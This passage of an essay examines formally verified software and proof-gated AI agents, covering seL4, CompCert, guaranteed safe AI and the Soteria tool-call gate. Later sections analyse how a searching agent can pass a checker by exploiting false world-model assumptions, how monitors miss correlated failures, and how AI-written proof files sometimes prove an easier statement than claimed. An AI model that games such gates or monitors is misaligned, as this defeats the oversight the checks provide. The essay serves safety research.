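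Engineers then rebuilt the software on the mission computer around seL4. They moved the existing Linux software into virtual machines, separated the untrusted camera software from the rest, and gradually moved critical functions out of Linux. In a later trial, the red team had six weeks and started with full control of one Linux virtual machine, but could not break out of it or disrupt the rest of the aircraft. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

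This was a demanding test of isolation because DARPA gave the red team access to Linux, which an attacker outside the aircraft would first have had to break into. The comparison with 2013 is also unusually direct, since the attackers faced the same aircraft before and after. But the engineers had changed the structure of the software as well as the kernel, so the trial can't separate the effect of the proof from that of the redesign. A small, careful kernel without a proof might also have survived six weeks.

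### CompCert in aircraft and nuclear plants

CompCert's known industrial users work mainly in aviation and nuclear power. According to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*, the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified the compiler in 2017 for a nuclear project, under standards for safety-critical software. Airbus is deploying it in undisclosed projects in Toulouse, and the Technical University of Munich uses it to develop flight-control software. A German research project used it to build a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

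These users gained speed as well as assurance. Developers of safety-critical software often switch off a compiler's optimisations because they can't easily check what the optimiser has done. AbsInt reports that on typical embedded processors, CompCert's code runs about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code and about 20% slower than GCC's code at its third optimisation level. MTU calculated upper limits on its programs' running times and found that CompCert reduced total processor load by about 28% compared with a conventional compiler.

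A list of customers shows that engineers and regulators trusted CompCert, but it doesn't show how often the compiler failed. AbsInt doesn't say how many compiled programs are in service or how many faults users have reported. It also somewhat overstates what the proof covers. It says the proof extends from the syntax tree to the generated assembly code, but the expansion and printing stages, where Monniaux and Boulmé found most of CompCert's errors, are unproved.

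### How users leave the verified configuration

The proofs don't apply to the kernel in many systems that run seL4. Murray and van Oorschot offer a way to understand why. As side effects, a proof can change a system's code and constrain how people deploy it. The two researchers compare the set P of changes and constraints that the proof requires with the set A of those that would stop real attacks. Ideally the two sets are the same. A change or constraint only in P makes the system slower or less functional without making users safer, while one only in A would stop an attack that the proof doesn't cover.

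Some members of P may even create new weaknesses. The seL4 team introduced a special scheduler so it could prove that no information leaks through stored data, but noted that this scheduler might introduce timing channels.

The confidentiality theorem holds only if device interrupts are disabled, so drivers have to check their devices repeatedly for events. Murray and van Oorschot call this "a severe deployment restriction for many". They also note that users live with a proof's drawbacks even if one of its other assumptions is false and they don't get the guarantee.

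A developer who finds such a constraint too limiting can often remove it by changing a build option, and the kernel will still compile and run. Murray and van Oorschot don't measure how often this happens, but the project's history shows plenty of reasons to do it. Enabling more processor cores makes a system faster, and more aggressive compiler optimisation may too, though it means trusting GCC again. Hosting companies want virtualisation on ordinary x86 servers, and car makers wanted the mixed-criticality features long before these had a proof. Four of the seven faults in the table affected only builds without a proof.

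The fixed timetable for scheduling domains was another such constraint. A guest operating system needs long turns on the processor while it starts up, and short turns afterwards so that each domain can respond quickly. A single timetable for the life of the system could not provide both. Proofcraft acknowledges that this made information-flow control hard to use in practice.

Some developers may have left the verified configuration without deciding to. Until July 2026, one option for 32-bit ARM builds with hypervisor mode had different defaults in verification and release builds, so anyone who accepted the release default got a different kernel from the one in the proof. The seL4 Foundation has made the defaults the same.

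The unverified builds share much of their source code with the verified ones, which may explain their low defect density, but no theorem covers an unverified build as a whole. On a build with two cores, for example, one core can change memory while the other is halfway through a step that the proof treats as undisturbed. Murray and van Oorschot call proof a brittle form of assurance because, when one assumption fails, it is hard to tell how much of the guarantee remains.

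The project has responded by extending the proofs to more of the configurations people use. Since November 2025, every ARM platform that seL4 supports has had a verified configuration. Proofcraft is also extending the proofs to systems that run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, which lets applications use several cores without a multicore kernel.

### Reading a record without failures

seL4's developers have an interest in reporting zero defects, and they decide which faults count. But they openly describe the other faults in their release notes, with the affected versions and an assessment of what an attacker could do. The kernel and its proofs have been open source since 2014, so outsiders can check the claim, and anyone who broke the proved code could publish an impressive result. CompCert's industrial use is harder for outsiders to check, because most of the public information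 comes from the company that sells it.

Many years without a reported fault are also weaker evidence than they seem. The cache fault on 64-bit ARM remained in released kernels for more than six years, and the bookkeeping fault on x86 for more than seven. Both were critical faults in unproved code, and an equally rare fault in proved code could have remained as long. The Foundation reports how long seL4 has been in service but not the number of devices or hours of operation, so nobody can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, as one can for a million random test programs. Comparing the proved and unproved parts of the kernel gives better evidence, because both have had the same users and test suites.

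The record also depends on which kinds of system were deployed. According to repeated remarks in the release notes, Microkit and CAmkES systems don't give their components the capabilities needed to trigger a fault. These systems run a fixed set of programs with fixed rights, which makes the proofs' conditions easier to meet and gives an attacker fewer system calls to try. Flight-control and reactor software is similarly undemanding for a compiler, because programmers usually write it under strict rules that exclude the more error-prone features of C. The assumptions would be much harder to meet in systems that create programs and hand out rights while running. The notes for the x86 bookkeeping fault say that in most such systems, components that allocate objects would commonly hold the capabilities needed to exploit it.

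## What a verifier-gated agent would have to assume

Unlike the fixed systems that suit seL4, a verifier-gated agent chooses new actions as it runs and needs a new proof for each one. Researchers have proposed several such agents since 2013. The early designs were theoretical, but in tests some recent ones have handled airline bookings and edited files.

### The suggester and the verifier

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple verifier-gated agent called the suggester-verifier agent. It has a fallback policy f, which gives a default action for every observation, and a suggester, an intelligent but not fully trusted program.

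1. The agent makes an observation o.
2. The suggester proposes an action a, with a formal proof that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)). EU(o, a) is the expected utility of a, meaning how good its results are on average.
3. A checker examines the proof. If it is valid, the agent does a.
4. If the proof is invalid or missing, the agent does f(o).

The proof establishes that the action's expected utility (EU) is at least as high as the default's. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a first default, since it is unlikely to destroy the world. Users have to trust the logic to prove only true statements, and they have to trust the definition of EU. The second is a much larger assumption, because the definition contains nearly all of the agent's model of its environment. If the model is wrong, the checker can't detect the error, because the model is part of the statement to be proved.

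The design comes from research on agents that rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of close copies of themselves. Suppose an agent considers a new version of itself that uses the same logic, T. The new version will act on whatever it can prove in T, so one way to approve it is to prove, in T, that everything T proves is true. That includes proving "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to proving that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a logic of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So the agent either can't approve an obviously safe successor in this way, or uses an inconsistent logic, in which it can prove any action safe.

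seL4's users can take the consistency of the logic for granted, but an agent that builds its own successors has to reason about it. Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial remedies. In one, each version uses a weaker logic than the last, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. The other allows any number of rewrites, but only for a restricted class of claims, such as that the AI does not destroy the world up to any given time.

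In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility without having to prove that their actions are good. Fallenstein and Soares never expected real agents to rely entirely on proofs, and called this unlikely in the abstract of their later paper on reasoning about smarter successors. The abstract appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New report* (2015).

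Self-modification is easier to check when the changes stay inside a formally described program. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose own rules can change while it runs. Each change needs a Lean proof that it extends the old rules without altering existing results. One accepted change makes (2 3 4), which applies the number 2 to 3 and 4, multiply the three numbers and give 24. The expression (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numeric result, because no such proof exists. Users have to trust Lean's proof kernel and the policy for accepting changes, but they don't need a model of anything outside the computer.

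### Provable contracts and world models

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proof-carrying code to physical devices. Under its "provable contracts", secure hardware would check a proof before a device acts. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not run without a proof that its product was safe. AI systems could write the code and the proofs but not the proof checker, and people would keep control of the specifications. The checker can be very small, and the paper cites one with 300 lines of Python. Users would also have to trust the specifications, the hardware's ability to detect tampering, and the formal models of the devices.

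A proof is about a formal model, and a physical device can do things that its model rules out, as memory chips do in a row-hammer attack. This limits Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They recognise the problem and list limiting the error that arises when a computation stands in for a physical system as a research challenge.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of systems with three separate parts. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proposal includes a world model because a specification of inputs and outputs alone can't require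 that nobody gets hurt. McCarthy made the same point about aircraft, noting that a program can correctly clear a plane to land and the plane may still not land safely.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for doubt about the model. Suppose that a system takes n steps and that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. If the system is provably safe in the model, it is safe in reality with probability at least

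(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a safety guarantee has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, it has only about a 37% chance of holding for 1,000 steps. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes that many steps in under two minutes. For a 99% chance of holding over 1,000 steps, the chance of failure at each step would have to be about one in 100,000. The verifier can't supply this failure rate, so somebody has to estimate it from tests or experience.

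One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read and check them. They accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict, especially in models of human behaviour. To model people, they suggest allowing a whole set of possible behaviours and finding a proof that covers all of them. They also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

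### Gates for language-model agents

Recent systems apply the same idea to language models that use software tools. The most detailed results come from *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of the same name. In that system, a language model translates a company's written policy and the descriptions of its tools into formulas, which people then check and correct. For each task, the model writes a plan as a flowchart of tool calls. The Dafny verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys the formulas, that each tool gets valid inputs and that the plan can't get stuck.

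One policy requires an airline agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. He and colleagues describe a plan that looks up the reservation, confirms that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan because the check for flown flights is missing, and the language model has to repair it. The agent may still depart from an accepted plan, so a monitor compares each tool call with the formulas and blocks any call that would violate them.

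He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and file handling, and recorded no violations. Four alternatives, three of which had guardrails of their own, followed the rules in at most 93% of tasks in any test. Soteria also helped agents finish the service tasks. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation when run with Soteria, compared with 56% with the best alternative.

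Most of the reduction in violations came from adding the monitor. On the 50 airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations from 13 to 10 with one language model and from 27 to 24 with another. Building plans from reusable verified parts changed these figures to 12 and 22, and adding the monitor brought both to zero. He et al. didn't report a version with Soteria's monitor but no plan, so it's hard to tell how much the plans contributed. Plans can ensure that a required later step happens, which a monitor that only blocks calls can't do. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it.

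The count of zero has the same weakness as seL4's. The monitor blocks calls that break the formulas, and the score counts breaches of the same formulas, so the score can miss breaches of a rule that someone translated wrongly or left out. He and colleagues did correct some formulas and add missing ones while auditing their results.

Without guardrails, Opus completed 30.2% of the file-handling tasks but broke rules in more than half of those. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without violations. The airline tasks cost about 80 cents each with Soteria and 32 cents without guardrails.

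The formulas describe only the record of tool calls. The airline rule requires a tool to have reported that the customer hasn't flown. If the airline's database is out of date, the agent can obey every formula and still cancel a trip the customer has already begun. Soteria compares each tool's result with the tool's formal description and stops if they conflict, but by then the tool has already acted.

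Other systems differ mainly in the information the gate uses. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) relies only on tool results and what users have said, never on the language model's own claims, and decides in microseconds. *ActGov* (2026) reduces the agent's history to a finite set of records before deciding whether to allow a call. Neither gate can take account of a fact that never reaches its records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of such checks depends as much on what the record contains as on what the specification language can express.

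Two designs use Lean. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a language model proposes an action, and a small runtime checks one condition before carrying it out and another afterwards. In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a language model writes a proof that a conclusion follows from the evidence, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. Tool outputs enter the proof as axioms, so the kernel can catch a faulty inference but not a false tool output.

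The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What the proof establishes | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Suggester-verifier agent | The action is at least as good as the default | The logic, the utility function and the world model inside it |
| Self-modifying interpreter | A change leaves existing results intact | The proof kernel and the policy for changes |
| Provable contracts | Code or a device meets its specification | The specification, the secure hardware and the models of devices |
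| Guaranteed safe AI | The system is safe in the world model, or unsafe with at most a stated probability | The world model, the safety specification and the verifier |
| Soteria | Every path through a plan obeys the formulas | The formulas, the descriptions of tools, Dafny and the monitor |
| Evidence checked in Lean | A conclusion follows from tool outputs | The tools, the translation of their outputs and the proof kernel |

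### Where software's assumptions reappear

Each main type of assumption in verified software has a counterpart in an agent. For each type, the table gives a recorded failure in verified software and a similar one that a robot might have.

| Verified software | Agent | Failure in software | Similar failure in a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | Sensors and actuators | Verdi treated part of a request as the whole | A distance sensor misses a glass door |
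| Hardware model | World model | seL4's model omitted processor state that could leak information | The model gives every floor the same grip |
| Functional specification | Definition of harm | IronFleet's specification let a server apply one request twice | The definition covers hitting a person but not knocking a shelf onto one |
| Undefined behaviour | Situations the model doesn't cover | A C program writes past the end of an array | Someone lifts the robot while it is moving |

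For an agent that works only with software, the sensors and actuators are the code that carries out tool calls and records their results. This code resembles Verdi's shim layer, and a team could test it in similar ways. Physical sensors are harder because even a working one gives only an estimate. The proof has to allow for a range of error, and someone has to establish that the range is wide enough.

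The world model is a larger assumption than a hardware model. Manufacturers design processors to follow a published manual, so engineers can check both the chip and the formal model against it. There is no such manual for floors, weather or people. The world model also has to describe where the agent's influence ends. Fallenstein and Soares assign a probability to the case where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the agent no longer simply observes and acts. A network card that writes directly to memory causes a comparable failure in seL4.

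Unlike a functional specification, a definition of harm has to cover the consequences of an action. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but an agent that plans well may satisfy the measure and still cause harm. Harm is easier to define for narrow tasks, such as preventing logins to a machine without the right password. It can also be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone even if they can't define correct behaviour for the component that recognises pedestrians.

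For an agent, the counterpart of undefined behaviour is the world departing from the verifier's model. CompCert's users can prove before running a program that it never does anything undefined, because the C code is a formal object. Nobody can prove in advance that the world will stay within a model, so the agent has to check as it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, for example, that a self-driving car have monitors that watch whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system before those assumptions fail. The backup would guarantee less but also assume less about the surroundings, a fallback that CompCert's theorem doesn't have.

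### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose that a robot is moving towards a crate at v = 2 m/s. After it decides to stop, t = 0.1 s passes before the brakes act, and they then slow it at a = 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m.

The suggester proposes to keep going until the crate is 1 m away and then brake. Since 0.7 is less than 1, the proof is valid, and the checker accepts it. But the floor is wet, and the brakes slow the robot at only 1.5 m/s². It now needs

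d = 0.2 + 4/3 ≈ 1.53 m,

so it hits the crate at about 1.3 m/s. Rechecking the proof would reveal nothing, because it correctly describes a robot that brakes at 4 m/s².

The braking rate was part of the world model, where it was easy to overlook. The developers can instead make it a premise of the theorem. The robot has 1 m in total and uses 0.2 m before the brakes act, so it has to stop within 0.8 m, which requires a braking rate above 2²/(2 × 0.8) = 2.5 m/s². The theorem becomes:

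*If the brakes slow the robot at more than 2.5 m/s² until it stops, it stops before reaching the crate.*

This theorem is true on both wet and dry floors. The brakes can lose more than a third of their dry-floor strength before the guarantee fails. Most importantly, the gate can now require evidence for the premise and block the action if there is none. It should block the action on the wet floor, because 1.5 is less than 2.5.

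Something then has to measure the braking rate. The robot could brake briefly and use its wheel and motion sensors to see how quickly it slows, but this tests only the floor it is on. Suppose the test gives 4 m/s² and a wet patch starts half a metre ahead when the robot begins its stop. The robot travels 0.2 m before the brakes act and slows well for the next 0.3 m, but then needs another 0.53 m on the wet floor. It needs 1.03 m in total, so it still hits the crate, though gently. The robot could use a camera to detect water ahead, but it would then need a second model that relates a floor's appearance to its grip. In either case, the sensor and the estimation method become part of the trusted computing base. The gate should also use the low end of the estimate, since a result of 3 m/s², give or take 1, doesn't establish the premise.

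The measurement also has to come early enough for the robot to stop. A refusal has worse consequences here than in CompCert's register allocator, because the robot keeps moving. If it detects the water only when the crate is 1 m away, it can't stop in time. Doing nothing, the default that Fallenstein and Soares suggest, would be worse still, because the robot would hit the crate at full speed.

The robot therefore needs a fallback that is still safe when the premise turns out to be false. It could, for example, assume the wet-floor braking rate of 1.5 m/s² until a measurement supports a higher one. The robot would then have to start braking at least 1.53 m from the crate, or approach more slowly. At 1.5 m/s it can stop within 0.9 m on the wet floor, so the original gap of 1 m is enough. The slower approach is safe on dry floors too, but an oily floor might need a lower speed limit.

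## How far the record carries over to agents that search

The robot on the wet floor had one plan, and its developers only had to worry about one premise. An agent that searches compares many plans, drops those the checker rejects, and carries out the highest-scoring plan that remains. The record of seL4, CompCert and similar systems supports some predictions about such an agent, but part of the record may not carry over because none of those systems chooses its own actions.

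### Predictions and how they could fail

A good proof checker should rarely be the part that fails first. The usual reason, given by Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction*, is that a language model's hallucinations don't matter because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann also thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past such a small program, but the faults people found in Lean in 2026 show that this is too strong when someone is looking for a way to do it.

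Investigators could test the prediction by examining every harmful action that a gate has allowed. If all the assumptions behind a proof were true, the proof itself must have been invalid. The prediction would be wrong if invalid proofs accounted for many of these cases, say one in ten. Operators could also look for invalid proofs before any harm occurs, by keeping every accepted proof and rechecking it with newer and independent checkers.

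Failures should cluster at the checker's interfaces with the sensors, the actuators and the specification, as they did in the shim layers that Fonseca and colleagues audited. This prediction would be wrong if most failures came from other trusted parts, such as the operating system, the compiler or the processor.

Early evidence from AI-written mathematics suggests that specifications deserve attention. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files accompanying OpenAI's 722 papers of October 2026 did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. These mismatches don't show deliberate cheating, but a model that stops as soon as some file passes the checker can end up proving an easier statement. The gate should therefore supply the statement and leave only the proof to the agent.

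The record also suggests that an assumption is easy to test once somebody has written it down. Anthropic and Theorem's October 2026 project included an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof can't show that the description is right, so the developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so involved edge cases that the developers already knew about.

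This kind of testing works for assumptions about specific behaviour that a tester can repeat. seL4's written assumption about timing channels was too broad to test this way. An assumption such as "people keep out of the loading bay" is easy to write but slow to test. Repeated failures from assumptions that a team had listed and tested would count against the prediction, as would a project that spent more effort testing its assumptions than writing its proofs.

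Testing these assumptions also requires a list of them. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and should publish a list of caveats with every proof. The Ethereum Foundation has published such a list for a partial verification of SP1, software that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. The trusted parts include the formal model of RISC-V processors, the tools that translate this model and SP1's own rules into Lean, and the theorem statements.

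### The proofs for 123 libraries

The main part of the October project also came with a list of limits. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source libraries with small programs that pass arbitrary data to a library and watch for crashes. Anthropic's model Claude turned 239 of these programs, from 123 libraries, into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives their content. For a compiled program P,

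∀x (x is smaller than 64 MB ⟹ P exits normally on x),

where a normal exit excludes crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them.

The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, which Rocq's kernel checked. A typical program had 18,000 processor instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude changed a library, the theorem covers only the changed version.

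The theorems apply to a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory, running on a modelled version of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover multithreaded programs, libraries that load while a program runs, or hardware faults. Anthropic is publishing some of the trusted components, along with specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe, and has invited outsiders to check the work.

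Proving facts about compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted base, but Keles considers what remains "still huge" because it includes formal models of the processor and of Linux. The theorems also don't cover the compiled code that most people run. An x86 laptop, for example, runs different instructions compiled from the same source. Its owner still benefits from the corrections to the source code. This limit may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on a 64-bit x86 processor.

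A more lasting limit is the property being proved, which is only that the code exits normally on every input. A login function that accepts every password can satisfy that. Such a mistake is a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. Claude did prove a stronger property in one case, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format, but most software has no such standard.

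AI-written proofs may have a worse record than seL4 and CompCert. Keles points out that people trusted those projects to prove something worthwhile because a researcher's reputation depended on it. Reviewers then examined the theorems, and other teams built on them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, and reviewers can't give all of it the same attention. The company Runtime Verification reports a similar shift in its own work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) find that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions.

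### One proposal in a million

People who compile a program with CompCert want it to work, so they don't search through a million versions of it for one that CompCert's assumptions fail to cover. An agent may do something very close to this without anyone intending it.

Suppose that one of the agent's assumptions is false, and that one acceptable proposal in a million exploits it. By "acceptable" I mean only that the checker accepts the proof. If the agent considers n independent proposals, the chance that at least one of them exploits the assumption is

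1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

For n = 1,000,000 this is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

A bad proposal does no harm unless the agent chooses it, so the risk depends on how the agent chooses. If it picks an accepted proposal at random, its chance of picking a bad one stays at one in a million, however many it considers. If bad proposals always have the highest scores, the agent picks a bad one whenever the accepted proposals include one.

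| Accepted proposals considered | Chance of a bad action, random choice | Chance of a bad action, bad proposals score highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | more than 99.99% |

Bad proposals will often score highest. For example, a delivery robot might choose between 1,000 routes across a building, using a map that leaves out a glass wall. One route goes straight through the wall. The proof that this route is clear succeeds because the wall isn't on the map, and the route looks faster than any real one. A robot that picks the fastest route will hit the wall on its first trip, while one that picks at random would hit it about once in 1,000 trips.

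The opposite mistake, a wall on the map that isn't in the building, only makes the robot take a longer route. Selection therefore favours errors that make the world look easier than it is. It doesn't favour errors that have no effect on the score, so the random column of the table is the better guide to those.

The 63% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any real agent. Proposals from one language model tend to resemble each other, so a million of them may contain far fewer distinct ideas. But an agent that revises its rejected plans learns what the checker will accept, and can reach an unusual proposal much sooner than by random sampling. Neither effect requires the agent to know that the assumption is false.

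Testing can in principle show that bad proposals are rare enough. To keep the chance of a bad proposal below 1% over a million proposals, the rate has to be below about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million independent trials without a failure. The trials also have to run in the real environment, because a simulator that leaves out the glass wall would pass the same bad route. A team might manage this for a software agent with a fast copy of its tools, but not for a robot.

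Developers could also test the selection argument by letting the same agent choose from ten proposals on some tasks and from 10,000 on others, then comparing how often accepted actions go wrong. If the failure rate stayed level as the search grew, the worry would be mostly theoretical, and the record of systems that don't search would be a better guide than the table suggests.

### A world that reacts

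Unlike a processor, which carries out instructions the same way whatever program it runs, an agent's surroundings change in response to what the agent does. A model of those surroundings that was accurate on the first day can therefore become false because people used it.

Suppose a robot passes 200 people a day on a pavement, and that before it arrived, one person in 1,000 would step in front of a moving machine. At that rate, the robot makes an emergency stop about once every five days. If one emergency stop in 10,000 fails, it hits someone about once in 50,000 days. But people learn that the robot stops for them, and more of them step out. Once one person in 20 does so, the robot makes ten emergency stops a day and hits someone about once in 1,000 days. The original proof was correct, and the measurements behind it were accurate at the time.

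Similar problems arise in an economy, where an agent's large orders move the prices that its model treats as given, and other traders adjust their behaviour. No manual for a street or a market lists such reactions in advance. Some people will also look for ways to make the agent fail. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this as a reason to use proofs, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Their argument holds only for attacks that the world model includes, because the proof does not cover any others.

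### Dickson and the replies

The main published dispute about guaranteed safe AI concerns such models. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has such a proof for any machine at work in the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved properties of the computer's design, not that the rover would land. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

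Dickson thinks the dangers people most want to rule out are even harder to model. A proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful would need a model of what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection and likens asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson adds that even with a valid proof about a synthesiser, a buyer would have to establish that their machine matches the one in the proof, without defects or hidden changes.

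Supporters replied that Dickson had overstated their aim by describing them as promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe points out that the safety specification can include probabilities, in which case the approach aims for an upper limit on the chance of harm. This correction is fair for Dalrymple and colleagues, but it doesn't solve the modelling problem, because the limit is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

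Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark proposed provable contracts, answered that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, and don't have to verify existing ones. He also thinks that physics already provides exact laws for everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has models based on them. Others in the discussion doubted that the laws help much in practice, since engineers mostly rely on measurements at the scale they work at and build in large margins for what they can't calculate.

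A different objection applies even when an agent never touches anything physical. A proof can establish that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that a series of ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The specification would have to describe every system the program might reach and the bugs in each. This is a strong objection to any broad definition of harm, but a weaker one to Omohundro's narrower aim, in the same discussion, of protecting particular software, hardware and cryptography from attackers of a stated kind.

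Events since 2024 are consistent with what Dickson expected of AI. Dickson thought AI would probably help with theorem proving, and Claude's proofs for 123 libraries took only a few weeks. Dickson placed many of the greatest difficulties earlier, in modelling and specification, as do Tolmach and Klaus. Faster proofs do not reveal what a virus does in a human body, for example. For the most serious AI threats, Dickson expected major help from AI only once it was superintelligent, if ever.

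Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't see it as a substitute for work on AI safety. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can build a world model cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. The answer probably depends on whether the model describes a password check, a warehouse or a human body.

### Monitoring the premises

A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but one that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This would be right if the guarantee were unconditional. A theorem with a premise about the world still needs a monitor, which could work as follows:

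1. The developers state the premise as a quantity that the agent can measure, together with the limit at which the proof stops applying.
2. The monitor estimates the quantity and the possible error in the estimate.
3. If the estimate, allowing for error, comes too close to the limit, the gate stops accepting new actions.
4. The agent switches to a fallback, which has its own proof with weaker premises.

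Write P for the original premise, D for detecting its failure in time, and Q for the fallback's premises. The agent is then safe if

P ∨ (D ∧ Q).

Suppose P fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one in 100 of those failures, and Q is false in one in 100 of the failures it catches. The system then fails about once in 50,000 hours, one-fiftieth as often as it would without a monitor.

This calculation assumes that the failures have separate causes. If the same camera guides the robot and watches for people, fog can disrupt both. Suppose fog causes one in five failures of P and always blinds the monitor. The arrangement then fails about once in 4,600 hours, which removes most of the benefit. Search can make this worse, because an agent that chooses between many routes may favour one where glare hides an obstacle from the camera. A gate should therefore treat a missing or doubtful measurement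 as a failed premise.

Monitoring also can't help with every assumption. Sensors can measure grip, distance or temperature, but they can't detect what a definition of harm leaves out. People have to look for examples that the specification gets wrong, preferably before the agent finds them.

### Cautious models, narrow tasks and harder tests

An agent that searches can exploit a false assumption. One way to remove such an assumption is to have the world model allow everything that could plausibly happen. seL4's proof treats the programs outside the kernel this way, so it holds however hard an attacker searches for a malicious one. A world model that is conservative enough rules out bad proposals however large the search, whereas monitoring and testing only make them rarer.

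With a more cautious model, the agent can prove fewer actions safe. Suppose a robot takes one second to pass a person standing 3 m from its path. If the model assumes that people move at up to 2.5 m/s, the person can't reach the path in time, and the robot may go ahead. But a sprinter can cover 7 m in a second. A model that allows for sprinters makes the robot wait whenever anyone is within 7 m, which in a busy warehouse may be all day. The owner will then want the less cautious model back, just as users of seL4 had reasons to leave the verified configuration.

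A gate can also block safe actions because the agent fails to find proofs for them. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* observes that a formal model can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about. For example, working through a list in a proof assistant may be easy from the front but difficult from the back.

Narrow tasks ease both problems. An agent limited to six tools, each with a fixed format, has less room to search than one that can write and run any program. Restricting its access also removes assumptions. If the agent has no network connection, nobody has to prove that its requests will never trigger a bug in a remote database server. seL4's safest deployments are similarly restricted, running a fixed set of programs with fixed rights. However, people want agents for broader tasks, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that systems restricted to what developers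 can verify would compete with general ones.

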